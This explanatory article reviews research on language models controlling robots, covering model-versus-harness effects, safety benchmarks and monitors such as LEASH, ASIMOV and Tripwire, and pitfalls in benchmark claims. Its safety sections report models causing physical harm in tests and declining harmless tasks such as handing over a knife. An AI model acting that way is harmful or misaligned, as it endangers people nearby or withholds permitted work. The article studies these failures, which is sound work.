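If the model and the interface contributed independently, this difference would be zero. A ready-made grasp helped DeepSeek more because it had more trouble grasping without one. K1's measuring tools and URAI's ready-made skills also narrowed the gaps between models. Richer images can widen them, since a model has to interpret the images. When Berman and colleagues gave models a view of a robot dog from behind instead of the view from its own camera, Opus 4.6's navigation score fell by 3.6 points and Mythos Preview's rose by 10.7.

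### Model against harness

Hickok concludes that the harness matters more than the model, while Wang and colleagues attribute at most 12 points to the harness in the *Embodied First Exam*. The two studies use "harness" differently. Hickok changed the robot interface, and Wang and colleagues changed the agent shell. The table gives the largest difference each team found from changing one part.

| Study | Model | Agent shell | Robot interface |
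|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 22 points | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 points, within Claude Code | 12 points | 40 points |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 points | – | 40 points |
| Hickok | 37 points | – | 50 points |

Changing the interface had the largest measured effect in every study that varied it, but this does not make the interface twice as important as the model, because each figure depends on how different the alternatives were. Wu and colleagues compared Astra with other recent models from the same company, and comparing it with a model from 2023 would have produced a much larger gap. Some of the interface changes also added abilities from elsewhere. Hickok's best interface includes a trained policy, and the 40 points in Wang and colleagues' row come from object states and resets that a real robot would not have.

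Removing one component can lower success as much as using a weaker model. *MotorMind* (2026) averaged 66.7% success with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and 83.3% with GPT-6 Sol. Without replanning, the Qwen version averaged 36.7%. In *Embodied-Harness* (2026), the full system succeeded in 59.5% of long tasks, compared with 32.1% without short-term memory and 29.0% when the full system used the best open-weight model.

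Newer models have contributed a lot. With the interface unchanged, Astra could control an arm directly in tasks where GPT-5.5 almost always failed, and in the same shell it wrote much better robot programs than GPT-5.6 Sol. The interface still determines how much of that ability the robot can use, and Astra went from 43% to 90% largely through changes to it. As with K1's measuring tools, the progress can't be divided into fixed shares for the model and the interface. None of these experiments ran a model from 2022 in a harness from 2026, so they don't measure how much the models have contributed over the whole period since SayCan.

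## What follows for the safety of robots run by language models?

A better model can make every robot connected to it more capable at once, while a better harness helps only the robots whose owners install it, so the two kinds of improvement call for different safety testing.

### A new model on an old robot

Most robots today run a model on board that engineers have adapted to that type of machine, so making a robot more intelligent is slow and deliberate work. Isola pointed out in September 2026 that this could change with general-purpose models, which run in data centres and are not tuned to any one robot. Once a robot's software gives such a model access to its sensors and motors, each new model can make the robot more capable without new hardware. Isola therefore expects intelligence to spread through existing machines much faster, even though language models still control robots far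 less well than dedicated systems do.

A model update could abruptly make a robot much more capable. On RoboDojo, GPT-5.5 almost always failed, while Astra took first place with the same interface. An owner who had concluded that a robot was too clumsy to do any damage with a kitchen knife could be wrong after an update. Operators should therefore repeat their safety tests whenever the model changes, and keep the old version running until the tests are finished.

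A robot's safety has to be tested separately from its ability to complete tasks. In *Tripwire* (2026), an agent writes small programs that interrupt the robot when a person gets in its way. In one test of 40 scenes, replacing GPT-6.1 Sol with another model only reduced the number of completed tasks from 15 to 13, but the number of scenes in which the robot touched the person rose from 9 to 17.

### A better harness for the same model

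Testing a model through a poor interface understates what other people could make it do. An evaluator who had tried only Wu and colleagues' first set-up would have seen less than half of what Astra could do on their RoboLab tasks. To find out what a model makes possible, evaluators should use the strongest harness they can build and treat the result as a lower limit on what the model can do. They should test again when a much better harness appears, even if the model is the same. To find out whether a particular robot is safe, they need to test its combination of model, harness and hardware.

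A better harness can also lead to new accidents. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), seven test episodes were unsafe, all with harnesses that had been through the improvement process. The rear of the same finger always made contact first. That part sits at least 12 millimetres lower than the fingertip, but the robot's tools reported only the fingertip's position. In six episodes the agent lowered the tip to 12 millimetres above the table, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. The harness accepted new facts only from tools, which kept out guesses but also any warning about the finger. The other harnesses had no unsafe episodes, but two of them reached their request limit more often and so grasped less often.

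### Where each design puts its checks

| Design | Main safety check | Who writes it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-and-motion planning | Preconditions and collision checks | People | Before the arm moves |
| Code as Policies | Limits inside primitives | People | Each time a program calls one |
| VoxPoser | Avoidance maps | The language model | Throughout the movement, as the planner replans |
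| Direct control | Whatever the layer below enforces | People | At each command |

A task-and-motion planner returns only plans that satisfy every constraint in its model of the world. Limits inside a primitive function are narrower. The function can cap the arm's speed no matter which program calls it, but it has no information about the program's purpose.

VoxPoser's avoidance maps are weaker than either, because the planner weighs avoidance against attraction. In the small grid example, the best path around the mug still crossed two cells with an avoidance score of 0.3. If the language model does not mark an object as something to avoid, the map does nothing to keep the robot away from it.

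Under direct control, protection varies by interface. Zhou and colleagues' interface, for example, enforces joint constraints but does not check for collisions. In the *Embodied First Exam* by Wang and colleagues, the software clips joint commands that exceed the robot's limits and reports each change to the agent. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that some of the recent harnesses it reviewed have safety checks, but these cover only the workspace boundary, the size of each step or collisions.

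Designers can also put safety rules in the prompt. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) does this with rules based on ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robots. One rule limits the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away. Such a rule works only if the model follows it every time. A controller that measures the distance and slows the robot can enforce the same limit without depending on the model.

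### Hot coffee in the mug

Suppose the mug in the bowl is full of hot coffee. Let $R(q)$ be the space that the robot and anything it is holding occupy in configuration $q$, and $O$ the space that other objects occupy. Apart from intended contacts, such as the fingers on the mug, a collision checker accepts a path $q(t)$ if

$$R(q(t))\cap O=\varnothing\quad\text{for every } t.$$

The condition contains shapes and positions but no temperatures, contents or purposes.

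| Situation | Result of the collision check |
|---|---|
| The elbow would hit the bowl | Rejects the path |
| A person reaches for the bowl after the arm has started | Rejects the path only if it runs again with new camera data |
| The gripper would tilt the mug and spill the coffee | Accepts the path |
| The arm would carry the mug over a laptop | Accepts the path |
| The user asks the robot to put a phone in a bowl of water | Accepts the path |

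People can write constraints for the dangers they foresee. A ReKep-style constraint can keep a mug upright, and a planner's domain file can include a predicate for hot liquids, provided the planner is told that the coffee is hot. But nobody can list every danger in advance. Harmful instructions are harder still for a planner to handle, because it can guarantee that a plan reaches the goal but not that the goal is a good one. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) gives the example of handing hot coffee to a child. A robot could do this without colliding with anything, so preventing it takes judgement, either from the model that runs the robot or from a separate checker.

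### Six models with a robot arm

Zhu and colleagues tested that judgement with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real robot arm. Some requests are plainly harmful, such as putting a phone in water. Others are harmless but need a careful route, such as moving a cup past a laptop. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell there. The team counted potential harm as harm, including carrying a knife over someone's hand. They also tested a safety layer called LEASH.

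| Model | Harm in simulation | With LEASH | Harm on the real arm | With LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 runs | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 2 of 13 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

Without LEASH, Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The models did worst when the request was harmless but the obvious way to carry it out was dangerous. Ordinary collision checks and force limits are still necessary, because some of the harm had nothing to do with judgement. Grok hit the table and the wrist camera, and Luna collided with people in simulation.

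LEASH uses a second, faster model to score safety from the camera images before the task starts, before each action, and again before the gripper opens or pours. The harness blocks anything that scores too low. These checks added less than 2% to the average running time with Astra and Sol. However, LEASH also gives the main model a written safety policy, and the experiment did not test the policy and the checks separately. In simulation, the first check stopped about half of the harmful requests, and the main model refused the rest when the policy was in its prompt. A good part of the improvement may therefore come from the written policy.

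Four models did no harm on the real arm, which is encouraging, but there were few runs. A robot that did harm in one run out of ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of completing 13 runs without harm. All four models also left the same two tasks unfinished: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. They mostly declined these tasks or never began them, although Astra and Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A low harm rate can simply mean that a robot does very little. One commercial robot model, tested on a related set of tasks, did no harm but safely completed only 28% of them.

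### Hazardous and harmless requests in pairs

The Embodied Safety Exam, one of the suites in the *Embodied First Exam*, has 72 tasks and pairs hazardous requests with benign ones of the same kind. The agent has to refuse the hazardous requests and carry out the benign ones, so it can't score well by refusing everything. Some hazards are hidden or appear only during the task. The grade depends on what physically happens in the simulation, so an agent gets no credit for a cautious explanation if it then causes the accident.

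Wang and colleagues used 50 of the tasks in their main comparison. The three strongest agents, including Astra, together succeeded in fewer than 60% of attempts under realistic conditions. Astra failed 13 tasks that at least one other agent solved, more than in any other suite. An agent can also fail by refusing a harmless request or dropping an object, so these figures don't measure how often the agents caused harm.

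The same agents exceeded 60% in only one of the larger suites, ManiGuard, where the instructions state the safety rules. That fits the results with LEASH's written policy. Current models seem better at following a safety rule than at noticing a hazard nobody has mentioned, though the suites differ in other ways too.

Neither set of tests has a category for discrimination, so a robot that served some people more readily than others could do well on all the tests described here. Zhu and colleagues cite *LLM-driven robots risk enacting discrimination, violence, and unlawful actions*, published in 2025 by Andrew Hundt and colleagues, for the risk that robots follow hazardous instructions.

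### ASIMOV

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark is named after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey written laws. In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build such laws into a machine because the laws were in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the benchmark together with "constitutions", sets of rules in ordinary language that a model can apply.

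For the second version, Jindal and colleagues turned reports from hospital emergency departments into written scenes and generated videos. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenes on average. The top models' accuracy fell to 74% when they had to judge how an action would change the risk. Accuracy was also lower when models had to recognise risks in video, by 27 points for Opus 4.1 and 40 points for GPT-5.

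Models did worst when they had to apply a robot's own limits. Given a maximum load or a type of gripper, they had to point to objects in a picture that the robot could handle safely. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of the answers included an object outside those limits. The models date from September 2025 and newer ones read images better, so these percentages are probably out of date. The gap between knowing about a danger in words and acting on that knowledge is harder to dismiss, because Zhu and colleagues found something similar with the models of late 2026.

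A robot also has to react in time. In the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury were off by 0.75 seconds on average. That accuracy is of little use if a model needs 18 seconds to answer, as Astra did on RoboMME. A monitor written in advance can react sooner. With the monitor from *Tripwire*, the robot touched a person in 32 of 168 scenes, compared with 66 for an ordinary agent harness and 86 for a trained policy alone, but more episodes ended with the task unfinished.

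*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced the latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, on 30 July. It tests, among other things, whether a reasoning model that directs a VLA refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new model did better than its predecessor and other frontier models on two other safety benchmarks, one for following safety instructions and one for detecting people nearby. The model also stopped a humanoid when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

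Google ran these tests on its own product and does not treat them as sufficient. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells customers not to use the model for safety-critical work, for example in health care or transport. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the company's layered approach, with the model's judgement on top and conventional systems such as collision avoidance underneath.

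### A standard for connecting machines

Isola's scenario depends on robots that a model can already connect to. Connecting the equipment in a laboratory or factory usually takes weeks or months, because most devices have their own programming interface. On 27 August 2026 (Fortune, 2026), Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, which it says cuts this to hours or minutes. The standard works with any AI model and any device that has a programmable interface.

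Its central part is a driver, the software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver specifies:

- simple commands to read a value, such as a temperature, or to set one;
- a common format that lets devices and agents find each other on a network;
- descriptions in ordinary language of facts that the code may not reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm;
- a reference file, generated from those descriptions, that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply.

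An agent can then control the device through the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect models to tools), a command line or code. With code, it can chain commands and let the machines run faster than the model can reason. In one test, Claude learned to align a laser by trial and error, then wrote a script that did the whole alignment without further input from the model.

Enforced limits give direct control a firmer safeguard, and a common file makes them easier to inspect. But like limits inside primitives, they still allow an arm to pour coffee over a laptop while staying within its permitted speed and load. The file also depends on the information users provide, either by writing the descriptions themselves or by answering an agent's questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's physical reasoning still requires expert oversight. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech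 had to explain to Claude that errors caused by foam in protein samples were a physical problem, not a software bug.

The preview went to selected laboratories and manufacturers. Universal Robots, which makes robot arms, plans to support the standard, and Hugging Face is adding it to its robotics library. The standard was not yet open source at the August announcement. The company said it would publish safety findings from the preview when it released the standard. It was still developing further safety evaluations and a plan for preventing physical misuse.

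## How can a claim of novelty about robot agents be checked?

Suppose a company announces that a general-purpose AI model has, for the first time, emptied a bowl and put a block in it "with no robot training and no predefined skills". Some parts of this claim may be new and others decades old, so it helps to check them separately:

1. Find out who or what supplied each part of the job: the breakdown into steps, the perception, the available actions, the check that a movement is physically possible, and the feedback.
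2. Look for the earliest system that had each part.
3. Look for the earliest system that combined the same parts.
4. Compare how reliably the old and new systems work, on the same tasks if possible.

If a part has no precedent, the claim contains a new idea. If every part has a precedent but nobody had combined them, the combination is new. If someone had already built the combination but it rarely succeeded, the claim describes an old idea that now works.

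| Part | Early robot system | Early system with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task breakdown | STRIPS, around 1970 | GPT-2 household plans, 2020 |
| Perception | Shakey's vision routines | PaLM-E, 2023, after training on robot data |
| Available actions | Shakey's ready-made actions | SayCan's skills and Code as Policies' programs, 2022; GPT-4's hand positions, 2023 |
| Geometric feasibility | Task-and-motion planners, by 2011 | Text2Motion, 2023 |
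| Feedback | PLANEX on Shakey | Inner Monologue, 2022 |

These are the latest possible dates, since a longer search may find something older. The wording of the claim matters too. Self-correction alone isn't new, because Shakey corrected its own mistakes, though its programmers had to specify what to check. A claim can also be too narrow to mean much, since almost any system is the first of its kind if its description has enough qualifications.

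### Who supplies what in six designs

The next table uses one example of each design: PDDLStream for task-and-motion planning, Agent as Policy for the coding agents of 2026, and the RoboDojo test of GPT-6 Astra for direct control.

| Design | Task breakdown | Perception | Available actions | Geometric feasibility | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-and-motion planning | Planner, using action descriptions written by people | Object models and estimated positions | Actions and samplers defined by people | Planner checks the whole plan | None after the first look, in the PR2 runs |
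| SayCan | Language model ranks skills | Trained skills and known locations | Fixed list of skills | Estimated success of the next skill only | Value functions use the new state, but the model gets no report |
| Code as Policies | Language model writes a program | Object detectors called by the program | Functions written by people | No check of the whole program | Only what the program looks for |
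| VoxPoser | GPT-4 splits the task into phases | Pretrained vision models and depth cameras | Planned hand paths and a ready-made push | Planner guides the hand, not the whole arm | Planner updates the path five times a second |
| Coding agent | Model, which can revise the plan | Model reads images and writes measuring programs | Seven commands and the model's own programs | Model's calculations, corrected after each movement | Images and position errors go to the model |
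| Direct control | Model, one movement at a time | Model reads images | Hand poses and gripper settings | Software looks for a joint path | Images and position errors go to the model |

The language model does more in the lower rows, but people still choose the cameras, write the prompt and build the interface. In the RoboDojo test, the prompt also described each task and its scoring stages. If the prompt for the bowl task mentioned that the bowl might be occupied, a person supplied part of the solution.

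Authors often publish tables comparing their system with earlier ones, and the choice of columns affects how new the system looks. Kwon and colleagues compared seven methods by whether they needed a language model, a vision model, ready-made motions, examples, a trajectory optimiser or robot training data. Their own method needed only a language model and a vision model. It also used a carefully developed prompt and calibrated depth cameras, but the table had no column for either. The table listed VoxPoser as needing no ready-made motions, although VoxPoser had one for pushing.

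### Phrases that need a second look

| Phrase | Usual meaning | What the system may still include |
|---|---|---|
| "Zero-shot" | No training on the task, and often no examples of it | A detailed task description or a prompt tuned on similar tasks |
| "Training-free" | Nobody changed the model's weights for this work | Pretrained object detectors, grasp networks or trained policies |
| "No predefined skills" | No function that picks up or places an object | A motion planner, prewritten pushes or tools written by another model |

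A prompt without examples can still take a lot of work to write. Kwon and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often used the phrase "clear objects and the tabletop" in its reasoning, so they added that phrase to the prompt. When they removed it, performance fell. Their method was still zero-shot by the usual definition, but reproducing their results would require the same prompt.

Tools can also contain the work of a stronger model. *RegHarness* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used one inexpensive model for every role while the robot was working, with no VLA and no demonstrations. Between runs, however, Claude Opus 5.5 read the logs of failed attempts and improved the robot's skills, using an estimated 9.9 billion input tokens for the main benchmark, most of them read from the provider's cache. The robot also used a pretrained network to choose grasps. The paper reports all of this, but someone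 who read only a headline about an inexpensive model would miss it.

### When the test is too close to the training

LIBERO is a set of simulated tasks that many researchers use to compare VLAs. Its test tasks differ from its training tasks only by small changes in the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) made larger changes and tested three VLAs that scored above 90% on the original benchmark: OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. When objects moved or the task changed slightly, success fell to nearly zero in most cases. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two failed completely.

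Zhou and colleagues then looked at how the models failed. In one test, the instruction was to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, but a can of alphabet soup stood in its place. The robot picked up the soup. With no object there, it grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood. It made almost the same movement when the instruction was "fdsgfdsgsd". In another test, it could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on separately, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

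The grasp at empty air is strong evidence of memorisation, since nothing in the image could justify it. The nonsense instruction also shows why a high score can be misleading. A model whose behaviour does not depend on its instructions will seem robust when researchers reword them.

Researchers still report small gains on the original LIBERO benchmark. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of 97.6%, 1.1 points above an earlier model. Given the LIBERO-PRO results, such a lead is weak evidence that a robot would do better in a different kitchen.

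General-purpose models seem to depend less on a familiar layout than trained policies do. Ge and colleagues cite RoboDojo results in which trained policies typically kept 12–16% of their success when the layout was randomised, while Astra kept 87% with the benchmark's own tools. But developers can tune a harness to a benchmark even if the model has never trained on it. HarnessPAI scored 96.5% on LIBERO-PRO, the highest in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, and its developers had improved its programs on 15 of the 50 random seeds used in the final test.

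### Was the comparison fair?

When a new harness with a new model beats an old harness with an old model, some of the improvement may come from the model. Liu and colleagues addressed this by rerunning RATs, the robot agent they had built on, with the same inexpensive model as their own system. They also found that 36 of the 45 RATs skills in use could not run under the default test interface, so they gave the baseline the full set of perception functions. Their own system's lead would probably have looked larger under the default interface.

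For both systems, the simulator also checked whether the task was complete, and an agent could keep trying until this check passed or it ran out of attempts. A robot in a home would not have this check. In 56 of the RegHarness system's 260 successes, the check ended the trial although the system's own auditor had not proposed to accept the last step. The comparison is still useful because both systems had the check, but neither score measures how often a robot would recognise success by itself.

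Testing a system on the tasks that guided its development is harder to avoid. Liu and colleagues used only the first of five starting arrangements for each of 60 tasks while developing their system. It solved 54 tasks from that arrangement and between 49 and 53 from each of the others, so it had not merely learned one set of positions. But the tasks were the same, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar ones.

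Reporting only the best of several versions also raises a score. *SuperSuit* (2026), a study of mobile robots, tested three saved versions of each policy 20 times each, reported the best, and states that this inflates its success rates. If all three versions had a true success rate of 50%, the best score would average about 59%.

Videos and pictures usually involve some selection too. Simonian's painting was the result of five attempts, according to Williams. In *RegHarness*, the photographs of the example task come from a preparation run, not from the scored trials. Qu and colleagues assembled recorded frames into a sequence to illustrate an agent tracking an object on a conveyor, and they label it as a schematic. A single video can prove that something is possible if the conditions are clear, but calculating a success rate requires counting the failures as well.

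### What twenty trials can show

A result of 19 successes in 20 attempts does not mean that the robot will succeed 95% of the time in future. A confidence interval gives a range of long-run success rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. For $s$ successes in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval runs between

$$\frac{s+\frac{z^2}{2}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{s(n-s)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}}{n+z^2}.$$

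For 19 of 20, this is

$$\frac{20.92\pm 2.71}{23.84},$$

or about 76% to 99%. For 3 of 5, it is

$$\frac{4.92\pm 2.88}{8.84},$$

or about 23% to 88%.

| Test | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Astra puts a block in a bowl | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Astra pours balls with the URAI tools | 3 of 5 | 23–88% |
| Embo-Harness on a real arm | 15 of 20 | 53–89% |
| Its starting set-up on the same arm | 7 of 20 | 18–57% |
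| One successful demonstration | 1 of 1 | 21–100% |

The two Embo-Harness intervals overlap slightly, but this does not show that the set-ups are equally good. Under Fisher's exact test, which compares the results directly, equally good set-ups would differ this much in only about 2.5% of experiments. The last row is also valid only if nobody selected the demonstration from several attempts.

The formula treats the trials as independent, which they often are not. Liu and colleagues' 300 trials came from 60 tasks, and trials of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Their 260 successes give a Wilson interval of 82–90%, which widened to 80–93% when they accounted for the grouping. No interval corrects for a biased baseline or for tuning on the test tasks.

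### Guidance for evaluating robots

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend that, besides reporting success rates, researchers describe the test conditions, use other measures of performance, analyse the results statistically and explain how the robot failed. Researchers should write the success criteria before the test and have someone else score the runs. They should also alternate between the systems being compared without telling the operator which one is running.

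This advice does not specify how many trials are enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, recommends about 100 real trials to estimate one success rate to within ten percentage points. To detect a 20-point difference between two systems, it recommends 57 pairs of trials, with both systems starting from the same arrangement in each pair. Of the 113 surveyed papers that present new methods, 89 tested a real robot, and 19 of those never reported the number of trials. Among the papers that reported trials for each task or condition, the most common number was 10.

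Nobody has yet tried the survey's full procedure, which would take 942 real trials to compare two systems on three tasks, or about 16 hours at one minute per trial. If each trial took 37 minutes, the time the original Agent as Policy needed to assemble its parts, the comparison would take more than three weeks of continuous operation. Researchers can save time by scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that uses such scores and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The survey of robot hands cites a case in which graded scores established a difference in 18 trials, while pass-or-fail scores would have needed 80.

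Readers also need to know what a result covers. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) proposes a minimum record for each evaluation, including the number of successes and trials for every task, the objects and places that were new to the system, and any possible overlap with the training data.

### "General models can control robots without robot training"

Researchers had already shown the basic idea in 2023, with ChatGPT in simulated navigation and with GPT-4 on a real arm in open loop. Giving a model feedback goes back at least to Inner Monologue, so the claim describes an old idea that now works much better, in a closed loop and on some tasks.

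Other recent models can do this too. A Y Combinator company profile reports that Claude Fable 5 controlled robot arms in simple tasks and sometimes did better than openly available VLAs. The profile is undated and gives no success rates, so it does not establish which model was first.

"Without robot training" also needs a definition. These tests did not require training Astra on recorded robot movements, but a general-purpose model may have learned from robotics papers, manuals and code. When Wu and colleagues asked Astra for joint angles, it gave them directly in only about 30% of cases. It often wrote code for inverse kinematics instead, which shows useful knowledge of robotics, even if that knowledge came from general training.

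"Control" can also refer to different jobs, so headlines that seem to contradict each other may both be accurate. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* is about earlier models that had to write a complete program in one attempt. Williams's headline that Astra is "shockingly good at robotics" describes a newer model that could look at its results and try again.

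The evidence for the bowl task is good but narrow, since Astra nearly always failed with the puzzle piece. RoboCurve limited Astra to 20 calls per attempt and the arm to 25% of its full speed, and attempts took two and a half minutes on average. 机器之心 describes a more ambitious demonstration: a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University gave Astra a video of a person doing a new task, and the robot copied it on the first try. Learning from demonstrations in a prompt also had precedents by 2024, and one success is weak evidence of reliability.

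The best defence of the claim is that reliability can itself be the advance. If each step of a ten-step job succeeds 60% of the time and the robot cannot recover from mistakes, it finishes the job in

$$0.6^{10}\approx 0.6\%$$

of attempts. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, it finishes in

$$0.95^{10}\approx 60\%.$$

A new model can make a useless robot sometimes useful, even if the design stays the same. GPT-5.5 almost always failed on RoboDojo with the same interface that Astra used, so a large part of this progress came from the model. The claim of novelty is reasonable if it says which tasks Astra can do. It would be wrong to conclude that general-purpose models can now control robots reliably across tasks, or that nobody had tried this before September 2026.

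### Frontier models as a new paradigm

In *Embo-Harness*, Wu and colleagues say that Astra and similar models enable "a new paradigm". They divide robot harnesses into three kinds: those in which the model uses tools or writes code, those in which it directs a trained robot policy, and the new kind, in which the frontier model chooses the robot's actions itself and observes the results.

They do not claim to have invented the third kind and credit several other recent studies with showing that it works. The 2023 experiments with ChatGPT and GPT-4 are also clear precedents. The three kinds also overlap. In the highest-scoring version of Embo-Harness, a VLA proposes every action and Astra refines it, which combines the second and third kinds. When Astra writes code to calculate joint angles, its work belongs partly to the first.

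The strongest argument for keeping the distinction comes from one of the team's experiments. When Astra could choose at each step whether to act itself or hand control to a VLA, success on the 20 development tasks fell from 90.0% to 58.3%, because it handed over most of the movements even when the VLA was unreliable. When Astra instead had to refine each of the VLA's proposals, success rose to 96.7%. The same two models gave very different results depending on which one determined the final movement, so it is useful to have a name for the arrangement.

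Calling it a paradigm is harder to justify. Its parts had already been combined in the same basic way, and the experiments used one main model on a fairly narrow set of tasks. The comparison of design choices is more original than the category. The final score across all 120 RoboLab tasks was 26.2 points above the strongest earlier result, but Wu and colleagues compared it with a published score, so we can't tell how much of the lead comes from their design.

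### The harness papers of autumn 2026

So many teams published robot harnesses in the autumn of 2026 that several included tables to show how theirs differed. Qu and colleagues compared *Robo Harness* with eleven other systems, and Liu and colleagues compared *RegHarness* with five. The two tables are based on different evidence.

| | Qu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | One version of each system's released code | What each paper reports |
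| Possible meaning of a cross | The feature is missing from that version | The paper does not report the feature |
| What their own system lacks | None of the listed features | An automatic test for accepting changes |

Code can reveal what a paper leaves out. In the survey of robot hands, 8 of 63 papers with readable code gave a value that differed from the one in their code. Liu and colleagues note that the Auriga paper does not state who revised the harness between runs. In the released code, Qu and colleagues found a queue of experiments for revising the harness.

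For nearly every system, Qu and colleagues also name the exact version of the code they inspected, so others can check their judgements. But they read the code without running it, and other versions may behave differently. They chose the nine features in the table themselves, and only their own system has all nine.

The table in *Robo Harness* still helps to locate what is new. Seven of its features concern the harness itself, such as whether the agent can edit its own tools or learn about a new robot from a description. OpenRUA, another system from that autumn, has all seven, one of them with a qualification. ASPIRE, which appeared in July, also has all seven, with more qualifications. The other two features concern training: improving the model and the harness together, and training one model on several kinds of robot. The table lists one other system with each of these, again with qualifications.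 According to its own table, then, *Robo Harness* is a new combination of features.

Their best defence is that the combination has a purpose. Because every robot and toolset appears to the agent as a folder of readable files, the team could train one model on data from all of them. Training on all the data instead of one source raised the average score from 0.20 to 0.34 on 50 kitchen tasks and from 0.15 to 0.23 on RoboDojo. Both results support the argument for a shared format, though the kitchen test had only 100 runs and RoboDojo only 42.

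Liu and colleagues make the narrower claim that none of the other recent systems they discuss does all three of these things: accept each step only after testing it from a reset scene, share one library of skills across tasks without a VLA, and measure the two kinds of improvement separately on the same trials. It is easier to be first when a claim combines three conditions. The released RATs code already had an option, off by default, to test steps from a reset scene. The RATs paper did not mention it, so a reader who looked only at the papers would have missed this precedent.

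However, the old option solved only 46 of 180 trials, fewer than the 71 that RATs solved without it. If a step kept failing, the program eventually accepted it anyway so that the plan could continue, and 46% of the steps it accepted had never passed their check. Liu and colleagues reused the part that resets the scene but required every accepted step to pass its check. They also improved the skills, and tested the two changes separately.

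| Trials solved out of 180 | Original RATs loop | New step-by-step loop |
|---|---|---|
| Original skills | 71 | 105 |
| Improved skills | 135 | 158 |

This is a good defence of work whose individual ideas have precedents. With the original skills, the new loop solved more than twice as many trials as the old reset option, although it also had other changes, such as longer time limits and extra planning rules. The table shows that better skills contributed more than the new loop, which comparing only the first and last systems would have hidden. The measured gain from the skills is probably somewhat too high, because the team developed them on the starting arrangement used in a third of the trials.

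The advantage is less certain on a real arm, where a person rather than software reset the scene when necessary. The new system succeeded in 28 of 45 trials, compared with 21 for RATs. A difference at least that large would occur in about 20% of such experiments even if the two systems were equally good.

Several of these teams were probably working at the same time without knowing about each other, so a few weeks' difference in publication dates is weak evidence of who had an idea first. Similar designs from separate teams are some evidence that the designs are useful, though the teams also had the same new models and many of the same benchmarks.
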